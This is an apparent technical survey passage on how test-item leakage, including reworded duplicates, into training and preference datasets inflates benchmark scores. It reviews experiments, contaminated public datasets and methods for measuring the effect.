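*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate near misses automatically. The program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph by a fixed rule and generates a new sentence from it. One rule turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". The others add a negation, remove a detail, or replace a word with its opposite or a broader term. A separate model then keeps only the sentences that it classifies, with more than 90% confidence, as contradicting the original.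 Two people each checked 200 results and found that the meaning had changed in 98–100% of them.

These rules cover reversed outcomes and swapped beneficiaries, but none is designed to change an amount. A developer would have to add a rule for that, which is easy with templates such as "You receive $10". They would also have to change the confidence filter, because it discards near misses that differ in meaning without contradicting the original.

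Someone other than the person who tunes the detector should write part of the test. Frias tried to repair the cosine threshold by also using word overlap. The repaired version reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the texts used to fit it, but 0.533 on texts written in a separate session.

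## What training on reworded test items does to scores

Every detector misses some reworded items, so a developer needs to know how much the missed ones can change a score. Researchers have measured this by training models on reworded test questions. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and logic, so applying the results to preference evaluations needs separate justification.

### Training on a reworded copy of the whole test

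Yang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. They had a language model reword every question in a benchmark, then fine-tuned small open models on the reworded questions. Besides MMLU, they used GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). One GSM8K problem asks how much a woman earns from selling eggs if her ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the answer are the same, but a check for ten shared words in a row finds no match.

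The table shows the percentage of questions that models with 13 billion parameters answered correctly:

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded questions | After training on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

GPT-4, a far stronger model, solved 67.0% of HumanEval at the time. Rewording the test items did little to prevent inflated scores, because training on the reworded items still produced between two thirds and nine tenths of the gain from training on the test itself.

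The MMLU score of 85.9 comes from rewording both the questions and their four answer options. When Yang and colleagues reworded only the questions, the score was 89.9. The gap was wider for translations into Chinese, with 93.7 for translated questions alone and 80.9 for translated questions and options. The models probably used the unchanged options to recognise the questions. In a forced-choice preference test, only the options vary, so the lower figures are the better guide for such a test.

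This experiment can't show how much a few accidental duplicates would raise a score. Every test question had a reworded copy in training, which left no untouched questions for comparison. Without them, it is unclear whether the models memorized the answers, got better at MMLU questions in general, or both. The MMLU models also trained on the reworded questions 16 times, far more often than a model would normally see an accidental duplicate.

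On MMLU and GSM8K, the prompts also differed, with five solved examples before each question for the original models and none for the fine-tuned models. Solved examples usually raise scores, so this difference probably made the gains look smaller than they were.

### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each benchmark into two halves. They trained a model on duplicates of one half (the *seen* items) and tested it on the original questions from both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a separate benchmark from a similar field to find out whether any improvement extended beyond the original benchmark.

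The model was the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Olmo 3. It doesn't normally reason at length before it answers, so a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote worked solutions for the training items. Spiesberger and colleagues made the duplicates differently for each benchmark:

- MuSR contains murder mysteries with two suspects, each generated from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. For the closest duplicates, a language model wrote a new story from the same tree. For others, it also changed one or more branches that don't affect who is guilty.
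- For the MBPP exercises, each duplicate had a reworded task and a newly written solution.
- ZebraLogic contains grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what. The duplicates combined rewording, shuffled clues and new categories, such as shapes in place of colours.

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Similar items" are the training texts with the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark that were not duplicates.

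| Training items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, same facts in a new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 | 29.3 |
| MuSR, similar items | 66.0 | – | 68.6 | 28.3 | 25.1 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |
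| MBPP, similar items | 46.4 | – | 48.8 | 55.3 | 53.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic, similar items | 36.9 | – | 22.9 | 50.1 | – |

#### The murder mysteries

Training on either exact copies or rewritten stories raised accuracy on MuSR by about 20 points, both on the half used for training and on the unseen half. The model never trained on the unseen mysteries in any form, so it can't have remembered their answers and must have learned something about how to solve this type of puzzle.

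Much of what the model learned probably came from the worked solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the training with solutions from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini. After training on exact copies, the model scored 87.1% with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries, and 82.5% with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%. Both times, it scored slightly below the model that wrote its solutions. A preference edit has no worked solutions to imitate, because the training answer is a single letter.

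The control score stayed flat, which suggests that the gain was specific to MuSR, but the evidence is weak. The control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, was so hard that the model scored 28%, close to the roughly 24% expected from random guessing. A real improvement in reasoning about crimes might not have raised that score.

#### The programming exercises and the logic puzzles

On MBPP, training on exact copies raised scores by 17 points on the seen half and 2 points on the unseen half, which is the classic pattern of memorization. Training on reworded exercises raised scores by 9 points on the seen half and 7 points on the unseen half. The 7-point gain is uncertain because it is the difference between two scores, each with a standard error of 3.4 points. If those scores are independent, the gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

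Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by nearly 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. The training seems to have made the model better at programming in general, possibly because the prompt for writing the new solutions asked for a comment explaining every line of code, which would be useful on any programming task.

Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised accuracy, and training on puzzles with all three changes combined lowered it by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the changed puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because the model had trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles before the experiment, including many of the "unseen" ones.

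#### Similar items that were not duplicates

Training on similar items changed the MuSR and MBPP scores by less than 3 points and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic is not enough to produce the gains. The MuSR result supports this less than it seems to, because the closest texts in Olmo 3's training data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none of them resembled a MuSR problem. If these texts also kept their original answers, the model was not trained on the kind of Opus solutions that had helped it with the duplicates.

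### A smaller dose

In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to match the rate of accidental duplication. From their search of Olmo 3's training data, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. They then applied this rate to MuSR.

They trained three models, each on 10,000 ordinary examples of instructions and replies. For a second version of each model, they replaced 500 of these examples with duplicates of 125 mysteries, four per mystery. For a third version, they used four exact copies of each mystery instead. The training went through the data ten times. The table compares the clean version with the one trained on reworded mysteries:

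| Model | Clean, unseen items | Reworded, unseen items | Gain on unseen items | Gain on seen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 | 15.3 |

All six gains are statistically significant. In each model, the gain on mysteries without duplicates was between two thirds and three quarters of the gain on mysteries with duplicates.

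The Olmo result is the least secure. After five passes through the data, its two versions scored about the same on unseen items, while both Qwen models already showed a significant gain. Between the fifth and tenth passes, Olmo's clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of its final gap.

The contamination was also heavier than "4 in 10,000" suggests, because that rate is for a single mystery. Duplicates of 125 mysteries were included, so MuSR material made up 5% of the training examples. Each mystery came up 40 times over the ten passes. The rate comes from simple programming exercises, which are common in training data, whereas Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment is best read as a test of moderate contamination of a whole benchmark.

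Training on exact copies produced a much larger gap between seen and unseen items than training on reworded ones. Qwen3-8B scored 99.2% on the mysteries it had trained on word for word and 65.6% on the rest, a gap of 34 points. When it trained on reworded mysteries instead, it scored 73.6% on those mysteries and 68.9% on the rest, a gap of 5 points. A developer who looks for leakage by comparing seen and unseen items could easily detect the exact copies and miss the reworded ones, although both raised the score on unseen items by a similar amount.

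### Why removing an item's own duplicates may not be enough

Dropping test questions that have reworded duplicates in the training data is the easiest remedy, but it can leave the score on the remaining questions inflated. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, a model trained on duplicates of half the questions scored 68.9% on the other half. A model trained without any duplicates scored 59.0% on those same questions, about 10 points lower.

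Removing the duplicates from the training data and retraining the model would bring the score back to 59.0% only if the detector found the duplicates of every test question. Any duplicates it missed could still raise the score on questions that have none.

A preference test can have the same problem. Suppose a developer writes 373 outcomes in a few recognisable styles, holds out 75, and misses rewordings of 30 of those in the training data. The other 45 may also become easier, because the model has learned how the editor treats outcomes of this kind. An outcome-disjoint split would not prevent these gains if the training and test outcomes come from the same list.

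However, a gain on new outcomes isn't necessarily inflation, because a developer who claims that an edit extends beyond its training outcomes hopes for such a gain. The claim fails only if the improvement is limited to outcomes that resemble the training list, as the MuSR gain may have been limited to murder mysteries. To find out, the developer needs a second set of outcomes from another source, to serve the same purpose as the control benchmark. The unedited model should already agree with the target on this set clearly more often than chance, or the set will be as uninformative as TrueDetective was.

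### Experiments in which removing overlap changed little

Other researchers have removed test questions from training data, trained again, and found almost no effect on scores. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) searched a web dataset for pages that contained both a question and at least one of its answer options from MMLU or HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. They deleted the matching text and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 and its HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4.

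Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ran a similar check on a larger set of benchmarks. They had found that a model scores higher on a group of benchmarks if its training documents use words at about the same frequencies as those benchmarks. To rule out leaked questions as the cause, they removed every document that shared 13 consecutive words with any of about 303,000 benchmark items, which was 0.13% of 630 million documents. They then selected documents again and trained a new 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch.

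| Training documents | Average score before removal | Average score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for similar word frequencies | 62.39 | 62.17 |
| Selected at random | 58.26 | 58.77 |

Repeating the training with a different random seed changes these averages by roughly half a point, so neither change means much.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because both teams removed only text that matched word for word. Yang and colleagues' reworded duck problem would have passed both filters. Such filters also removed few of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in real training data, as the previous section described. Kim and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a model cannot have memorized its test items if the training data has no overlap with the benchmarks. Their results support this only for verbatim copies, and they leave tests with paraphrases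 to future work.

There was also little to remove, because in Kim and colleagues' samples, fewer than 0.3% of the items in nine of the twelve benchmarks had a match. A passage that occurs once or twice among hundreds of millions of documents has far less influence than one that occurs 40 times in a small fine-tuning set.

A preference edit is much closer to the fine-tuning experiments. In Mazeika and colleagues' edit, the average outcome appeared in about 55 of the 10,196 training questions, or 54 per 10,000. If one of those outcomes were a reworded copy of a test outcome, it would appear more than 13 times as often in each pass through the training data as each mystery did in the second MuSR experiment. The comparison is rough, because each mystery came with the answer to a particular question, while an outcome is paired with many other outcomes.

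In Kim and colleagues' table, selecting documents for similar word frequencies still gave an advantage of 3.4 points after the overlap was gone, but the advantage did not extend consistently to four other benchmarks. Training text can apparently raise a score on particular tests just by resembling them, which seems to conflict with the finding that similar items gave no gain. The selected documents may have included reworded test questions, which the 13-word check would have missed. The studies also differed in scale, with Kim and colleagues training on 70 billion tokens of selected text and Spiesberger and colleagues only fine-tuning a finished model.

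### Leaks between preference pairs can raise or lower a score

Preference data can leak in ways that ordinary benchmarks can't, because the two items in a pair carry opposite labels. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes two such leaks in an earlier version of the work. The experiments used *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to predict which of two replies people preferred.

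One probe took as input the difference Δ between the activations for the two replies. Each pair produced two rows of data, Δ and −Δ, with opposite labels. The researchers split the rows at random, so the test set contained exact negations of training rows. A probe that has learned the right label for Δ can get −Δ right just by reversing its answer, so this probe's score of 84.5% doesn't measure how well it would do on new pairs. The same problem occurs in a forced-choice test when one order of the options is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

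The other probe classified one reply at a time. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data. The two replies shared many features because they came from the same conversation, but one was labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". The probe tended to identify the conversation from these features and give the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. It scored 21.75%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With both replies of each pair on the same side of the split, the probe scored above chance.

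An edited model could make the same mistake with near misses such as $10 and $10,000, so a developer who sees a low score can't assume the test is free of leakage.

### Do the results carry over to preference edits?

I found no experiment that deliberately included reworded outcomes in a preference edit and measured the effect on a forced-choice score. Any estimate of that effect has to come from the benchmark experiments and from research on how models respond to reworded outcomes.

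The closest design I found is in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which studies models that score replies according to human preferences. The researchers took 200 test examples from UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected replies, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite both replies using as few of the original words as possible. They checked 40 of the rewritten replies by hand and judged that 39 kept their meaning. The exception was a reply to a question with one correct answer, such as the name of a country. This design rewords only the test data, so it measures whether learned preferences carry over to new wording. To measure leakage, a developer could use the same rewriting method to add reworded test pairs to the training data.

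#### Reasons to expect a similar effect

Models seem to value an outcome similarly however it is worded, which is the best reason to expect leakage through reworded outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by estimating a separate set of utilities for each version of the questions. They report high correlations between the sets across seven languages, different wordings of the question, different option labels, and changes to spelling, spacing and punctuation.

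The language test is the most relevant because the outcomes were translated too. An outcome translated into French shares few words with its English original. If a model gives both nearly the same utility, it presumably treats them as the same outcome, and training that raises the value of one should raise the value of the other. Yang and colleagues found, using Chinese translations of MMLU, that answers learned in one language can carry over to another.

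The effect can also be large when items have few answer options. Accuracy on the MuSR mysteries rose by 20 points, although each has only two suspects.

#### Reasons for doubt

Mazeika and colleagues tested unedited models. GPT-4o's preferences come from a vast amount of varied text and later training, so it isn't surprising that they don't depend on exact wording. But an edit based on a few thousand questions in a fixed format might change a model's response to particular sentences without changing how it values the outcomes they describe. None of the tests reworded the outcomes within English, although translation is arguably a more demanding change.

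A high correlation also leaves room for many individual reversals. If two sets of utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that they rank two random outcomes in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

At a correlation of 0.95, the probability of agreement is 0.90, so the two wordings would disagree on one pair in ten. Most of these pairs would have closely matched responses, for which the answer learned from one wording would be least reliable for the other.

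Preference questions also have no fact to recall. Every accurate rewording of an MMLU question has the same correct answer, but the target for a preference question is whatever the editor or panel chose. Two wordings of the same pair can therefore have conflicting targets, and training on a reworded copy may then lower the score.

This last difference can also make leakage more damaging. A model may be able to infer a forgotten fact from others it has learned, but it has no independent way to discover an editor's unusual choices. A duplicate therefore adds little when the target matches the model's existing preferences, but a reworded copy may be the model's main source of information about the answer when the editor wants something the model would not have chosen. Before the edit, the preferences of Mazeika and colleagues' model matched the assembly's on 73.2% of the test questions, so duplicates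 could have made the most difference on the remaining 27%.

#### How large the effect could be

I think answers probably carry over between wordings of an outcome, because translation seems to change a model's utilities very little. But the largest benchmark gains, about 20 to 67 points, are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a preference test, because they come from experiments that duplicated half or all of a benchmark. A developer who has already grouped similar outcomes will have far fewer duplicates left.

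A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose an edited model is right on 80% of questions about two new outcomes and on 90% of questions about two outcomes it has trained on, with each familiar outcome adding 5 points. Suppose also that a share s of the held-out outcomes have an undetected rewording in training, and that a rewording helps as much as the original. A test question contains 2s such outcomes on average, so the score rises by 10s points:

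| Held-out outcomes with an undetected rewording | Expected inflation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 1 point |
| 50% | 5 points |

With 75 held-out outcomes, the standard error of the score is about 2 points or more, so the developer would not notice the inflation in the first two rows. In the third row, the test score would include half of the apparent advantage of familiar outcomes over new ones, which the test was supposed to exclude. The calculation leaves out any gain on outcomes that have no duplicate. Such gains made up most of the effect in the second MuSR experiment, and nobody seems to have measured them for preferences.

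## Leaks found in published preference and post-training datasets

In most of the experiments above, researchers added the duplicates on purpose. Accidental overlap has also been found in some public datasets for *post-training*, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. These datasets contain prompts and replies, not outcomes, so their overlap rates are a poor guide to the rates in outcome data, but the causes of the overlap are more likely to apply to both.

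### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a public collection of prompts, each with several model-written replies that GPT-4 rated. Developers use the ratings to pick a preferred and a rejected reply for each prompt, then train a model to favour the preferred one. Zephyr and Notus, two small open assistants, were trained on UltraFeedback this way.

Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions. Argilla, the company behind Notus, says researchers at the Allen Institute for AI discovered this. Nathan Lambert, who works at the institute, adds in his Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* that the prompts were also in the training data for the institute's own model, Tülu 2. Zephyr and Tülu 2 had some of the best TruthfulQA scores in their class. Neither account gives the number of prompts or explains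 how the researchers found them.

Argilla's staff had already browsed the dataset's top-rated replies, noticed that some were bad, and narrowed the fault down to about 2,000 examples, but they did not notice the TruthfulQA questions. A test question looks like any other question, so reading a dataset for quality is unlikely to reveal a leak unless the reader also compares the dataset with the test.

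The preferences leaked along with the prompts. They compared model-written replies, not TruthfulQA's own answers, but truthfulness was one of the four qualities that GPT-4 rated, so a label could still indicate which claim was true. Zephyr's developers took their labels from an overall score, while Argilla used the average of the four ratings for Notus, which changed the preferred reply for about half of all prompts. Zephyr scored 57.5 on TruthfulQA and Notus scored 54.4, but Argilla warns that both figures are probably inaccurate. Argilla reports no score for a version of Notus trained without the questions, so the size of the leak's effect on the scores is unknown.

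Argilla later released a version of the dataset without the TruthfulQA prompts. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) also used a decontaminated subset of 41,635 prompts.

#### Bias from a related judge

UltraFeedback could distort scores even if it shared no questions with the tests. GPT-4 rated the training replies and also judged the replies in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two of the main tests for Zephyr and Tülu 2. Interconnects suggests that this could count as a hard-to-measure form of contamination.

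Dawei Li and colleagues' 2025 paper *Preference Leakage* uses that name for a model judge's tendency to favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. This bias differs from the leaks discussed here because it can occur without any overlap between training and test items, so removing duplicates does not fix it.

The preference edit by Mazeika and colleagues has a similar dependence, because one model generated the simulated citizens' votes for both the training and the test questions. Even if the two sets of questions shared no outcomes, a high score would show agreement with that model's simulation of a citizen assembly. Measuring the edited model's agreement with real people would require votes from real people.

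### RewardBench prompts in Skywork's preference data

A *reward model* gives each reply a numerical score. RewardBench tests such models on prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected reply, and a model is right if it scores the chosen reply higher. It is one of the public benchmarks most similar to a forced-choice test.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of about 82,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on it, the larger of which ranked first on RewardBench. About a third of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. In the Magpie method, a model receives only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and generates both the message and the reply. Another reward model scored five replies to each generated prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies became the preferred and rejected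 ones.

Lambert, who also helped create RewardBench, published the overlap as natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The script compares only prompts and counts two as a match if they share any run of seven words. It matched 673 RewardBench prompts, including 233 mathematics problems and 297 programming exercises in six languages.

At least one match was a long verbatim copy. The script adds up the shared runs of 7, 8 and so on up to 13 words, so one unbroken shared passage of L words normally scores

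(L − 6) + (L − 7) + … + (L − 12) = 7L − 63.

The top match, an invitation to play a guessing game about the user's personality, scored 2,128, which is exactly what a single passage of 313 words would score. Llama 3.1 could not have written a copy that long by chance. natolambert suspects that Meta trained it on some of these prompts, and notes that some RewardBench prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

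Many other matches may be nothing more than stock phrases, because seven shared words is a low bar. In the first version of the data, 5,402 training prompts matched, about eight for every matched test prompt. Liu and colleagues ran the script on two other preference datasets as well:

| Training data | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
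| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

For version 0.2, Liu and colleagues deleted the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra but not from their other sources. This reduced the number of matching training prompts by 92% but the number of matched test prompts by only 32%. One remaining training prompt can match several test prompts, for example when RewardBench includes the same exercise in several programming languages. Developers who clean a dataset should therefore report how many test prompts still have a match, because the score depends on those prompts.

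#### Scores after cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both reward models on version 0.2. These are their RewardBench scores:

| Category | 8B model, v0.1 | 8B model, v0.2 | 27B model, v0.1 | 27B model, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

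The Reasoning score rose for both models. If the overlap had inflated the scores, Reasoning should have fallen most, because it contains the mathematics and programming items. Liu and colleagues also removed every remaining match and trained again, and the results were nearly identical.

They suggest that the deleted pairs may have taught preferences that differ from RewardBench's. This is plausible because only the prompts are known to have leaked. Llama 3.1 wrote new replies to them, and a reward model ranked those replies without using RewardBench's labels. Training on such a pair does not teach a model which of RewardBench's two replies is better, and it can lead the model to prefer the worse one. But the average gains after the deletion are only about half a point, so they are weak evidence that the overlap lowered the scores, though they do suggest that it did not raise them much.

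A check on prompts alone would be of no use for outcome preferences, because the outcomes correspond to RewardBench's replies, which the script ignores.

After the discovery, the RewardBench leaderboard began flagging models known to have trained on the Skywork data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (writing as zhilin123) objects that such a flag gives developers a reason to hide their data. The Skywork team trained its next reward model on 40 million pairs and did not release them, so outsiders can't search them for test items and have to look for signs of leakage in the model's behaviour.

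### Searches across many datasets

Lambert and colleagues compared public post-training datasets with all the tests they planned to use for Tülu 3. They matched prompts by shared 8-grams and considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test. The table shows some of the largest overlaps:

| Dataset | Test | Share of the test with a match |
|---|---|---|
| LMSys Chat 1M | Do-Anything-Now | 90.3% |
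| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 part | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now | 39.7% |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH | 30.7% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |

LMSys Chat, WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. Do-Anything-Now consists of prompts people used to make chatbots break their rules, so finding the same prompts in those conversations is unsurprising.

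Even if only 1% of the training data overlaps with a test, much of the test can be affected. WildGuardMix overlapped with almost 40% of the Do-Anything-Now test, but Lambert and colleagues removed only 1.1% of WildGuardMix to clean it.

The developers dropped any dataset that overlapped with the tests reserved for the final evaluation. If a dataset overlapped only with tests used during development, they kept a cleaned version when dropping it would have made the model much worse. Several rounds of cleaning lowered the model's performance slightly, which may be because the cleaning removed leaked answers or because it removed useful training examples.

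#### Reworded test items

In 2023, Yang and colleagues applied their embedding search and GPT-4 judge to public training sets. One of these, CodeAlpaca, contains 20,000 programming instructions written by an OpenAI model. It had reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems, or 12.8%. For example, both datasets include the task of writing code to sum the numbers from 1 to n.

The OpenAI model could have produced this without copying HumanEval. Adding up the numbers from 1 to n is a standard beginner's exercise, and a 500,000-item sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, contained versions of 18.9% of the HumanEval problems, though that sample was 25 times the size of CodeAlpaca. Whether a match is a copy or a coincidence makes no difference to the test, since a model trained on it has seen the solution either way.

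Yang and colleagues also found rewordings within a single benchmark, MATH, where 79 of the 5,000 test problems had a reworded version among the 7,500 training problems. For example, one test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. MATH is the case most like a list of outcomes that one team writes and then splits between training and evaluation. The rate of 1.6% is low, although the search may have missed some rewordings. In MathInstruct, a larger training set that draws on MATH, they found rewordings of 769 test problems, or 15.4%.

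#### The data behind Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, including about 260,000 preference pairs. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. The preference pairs contained duplicates from both tests. For MBPP, they compared problems and solutions together against the training prompts and replies.

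Under their functional definition, these rates include problems that share only a solution method, so a count of rewordings alone would be lower, at least for CodeForces. But the search covered very little of the pretraining data and must have missed some duplicates.

The same search found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles copied verbatim in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The preference pairs contained no verbatim copies. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

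The effect of a leak is hard to infer from a model's scores at successive training stages. Olmo 3's published ZebraLogic scores were 18% before preference training, 28.4% after it and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The larger gain came during preference training, which used no copied puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute that gain to better reasoning and say the smaller one probably came from the copies in the reinforcement learning data, but reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's reasoning. Separating the two effects would require repeating reinforcement learning without the copied puzzles.

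### Rows from the same item on both sides of a split

A researcher can also create a leak while preparing data for a single experiment. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations which of several candidate answers was best. In earlier versions, Kirin built several rows of data from each source item and split the rows at random, so rows from the same item ended up in both the training and test sets.

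The overlap is almost complete, as it is under a random split of pairs. If each item yields four rows and a random 20% of all rows go to the test set, about 99% of test rows have another row from the same item in training. Rows from the same item can also be very similar, because some of the wrong candidates in Kirin's data are correct answers with an error inserted.

A second mistake inflated the results further. A classifier that compared two candidates had learned to favour the first one, and the test always showed the better candidate first.

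Kirin corrected the first mistake by keeping all rows from a question on the same side of the split, with a check in the code, and the second by scoring both orders. The newer classifier is also unable to favour a position. It scores candidate A against candidate B as

s(A, B) = wᵀ(h_A − h_B),

where h_A and h_B are the activations for the two candidates and w is a list of learned weights. Swapping the candidates only changes the sign of the score.

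In a preference edit, rows built from the same pair of outcomes, such as several phrasings of one question, should also be on the same side of the split, but this does not prevent item leakage.

### How the overlaps arose

Many of these leaks began with *shared sources*. Test makers and training-data makers often collect prompts from the same places, and later datasets copy earlier ones. ShareGPT, which overlaps with a fifth of TruthfulQA, supplied prompts to UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and HelpSteer2 became part of Skywork's data. Cleaning the original dataset doesn't clean the copies in other collections. Outcome lists can spread in the same way, so a developer who trains on outcomes from one published study and tests on outcomes from another should check whether the second study reused any from the first.

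Using one model to write both the training and evaluation pairs risks overlap, even if the developer never shows it the evaluation pairs. Llama 3.1 appears to have reproduced prompts from its own training. Lambert and colleagues also note that language models tend to fall into repetitive patterns when they generate data, so they had GPT-4o write prompts from the viewpoints of characters taken from a set of about 250,000 short descriptions. The same technique could diversify a list of outcomes, but two different characters can still wish for the same thing, such as a kayak, so the developer still has to compare the results.

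*Shared templates* can raise a score without any shared items. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues generated about 30,000 training instructions from IFEval's 25 types of constraint. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 on IFEval when trained with these and the other character-based data, and 53.6 without them. Lambert and colleagues disclosed this and built a second test with different constraints. The gain may well reflect a real skill, but IFEval alone can't show whether it extends to other kinds of instruction. The same caution applies to outcomes that share a template, such as "You receive".

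Finally, a filter finds only the overlaps that its user looks for. The ZebraLogic copies were verbatim, the easiest kind to detect, so most likely nobody had compared the reinforcement-learning data with that test. Liu and colleagues initially cleaned one of their sources and left matches in the others. Even with the TruthfulQA questions removed, UltraFeedback may still overlap with other tests. Developers who publish a "decontaminated" set of preference pairs should list the tests they checked it against. Anyone who evaluates a model on different tests has to repeat the comparison.

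## Testing the trained model for the effect of leaked items

Text matching can show that test items occur in the training data, but not that they raised the score. For example, after Liu and colleagues deleted thousands of matching pairs from Skywork's data, the retrained reward models scored slightly higher. To measure an overlap's effect, a developer has to examine the trained model's answers. Several methods do this, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

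### Scores by distance from the training data

The test that takes the least compute needs no further training. The developer finds the most similar training item for each test item, groups the test items by that similarity and scores the model on each group separately.

Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, did this with 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Their models predicted how well each peptide stops the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The similarity of two peptides was the share of their aligned sequences that matched. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured potency under a random split:

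| Most similar training peptide | Test peptides | Linear model | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50% identical | 231 | 0.448 | 0.498 |
| At least 80% identical | 1,494 | 0.631 | 0.729 |

The familiar peptides outnumber the unfamiliar ones by more than six to one, so they dominate the overall score. Over ten random splits, the linear model averaged 0.599 and the neural network 0.664. When Lavertu and colleagues kept similar peptides on the same side of the split, with equally large training sets, the linear model averaged 0.516 and the neural network 0.505, so the neural network no longer led. A developer who compares two editing methods on a test with leaked items could likewise pick the one that is better at memorizing.

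Unfamiliar items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. With preferences, the developer can check this by scoring the unedited model on the same groups. The similarity measure can also mislead, because a question's closest neighbour in training can be a near miss that needs a different answer. Groups of outcomes are safer if a person or a model judge has checked them. Each question has two outcomes, so it makes sense to sort questions by the less familiar one.

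Lavertu and colleagues advise choosing the similarity threshold based on how people will use the model. The developer collects examples of the inputs the model will receive in practice, measures how far each is from its nearest training item, and builds a test whose items have similar distances. For a broad claim about preferences, most of those distances will be large.

### Before and after the edit

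A developer can also compare how much the edit improved accuracy on flagged questions, which contain an outcome with a reworded duplicate in training, and on clean ones. The numbers below are invented, with 400 questions in each group:

| | Before the edit | After the edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged questions | 74% | 92% | 18 points |
| Clean questions | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| Difference | 4 points | 10 points | 6 points |

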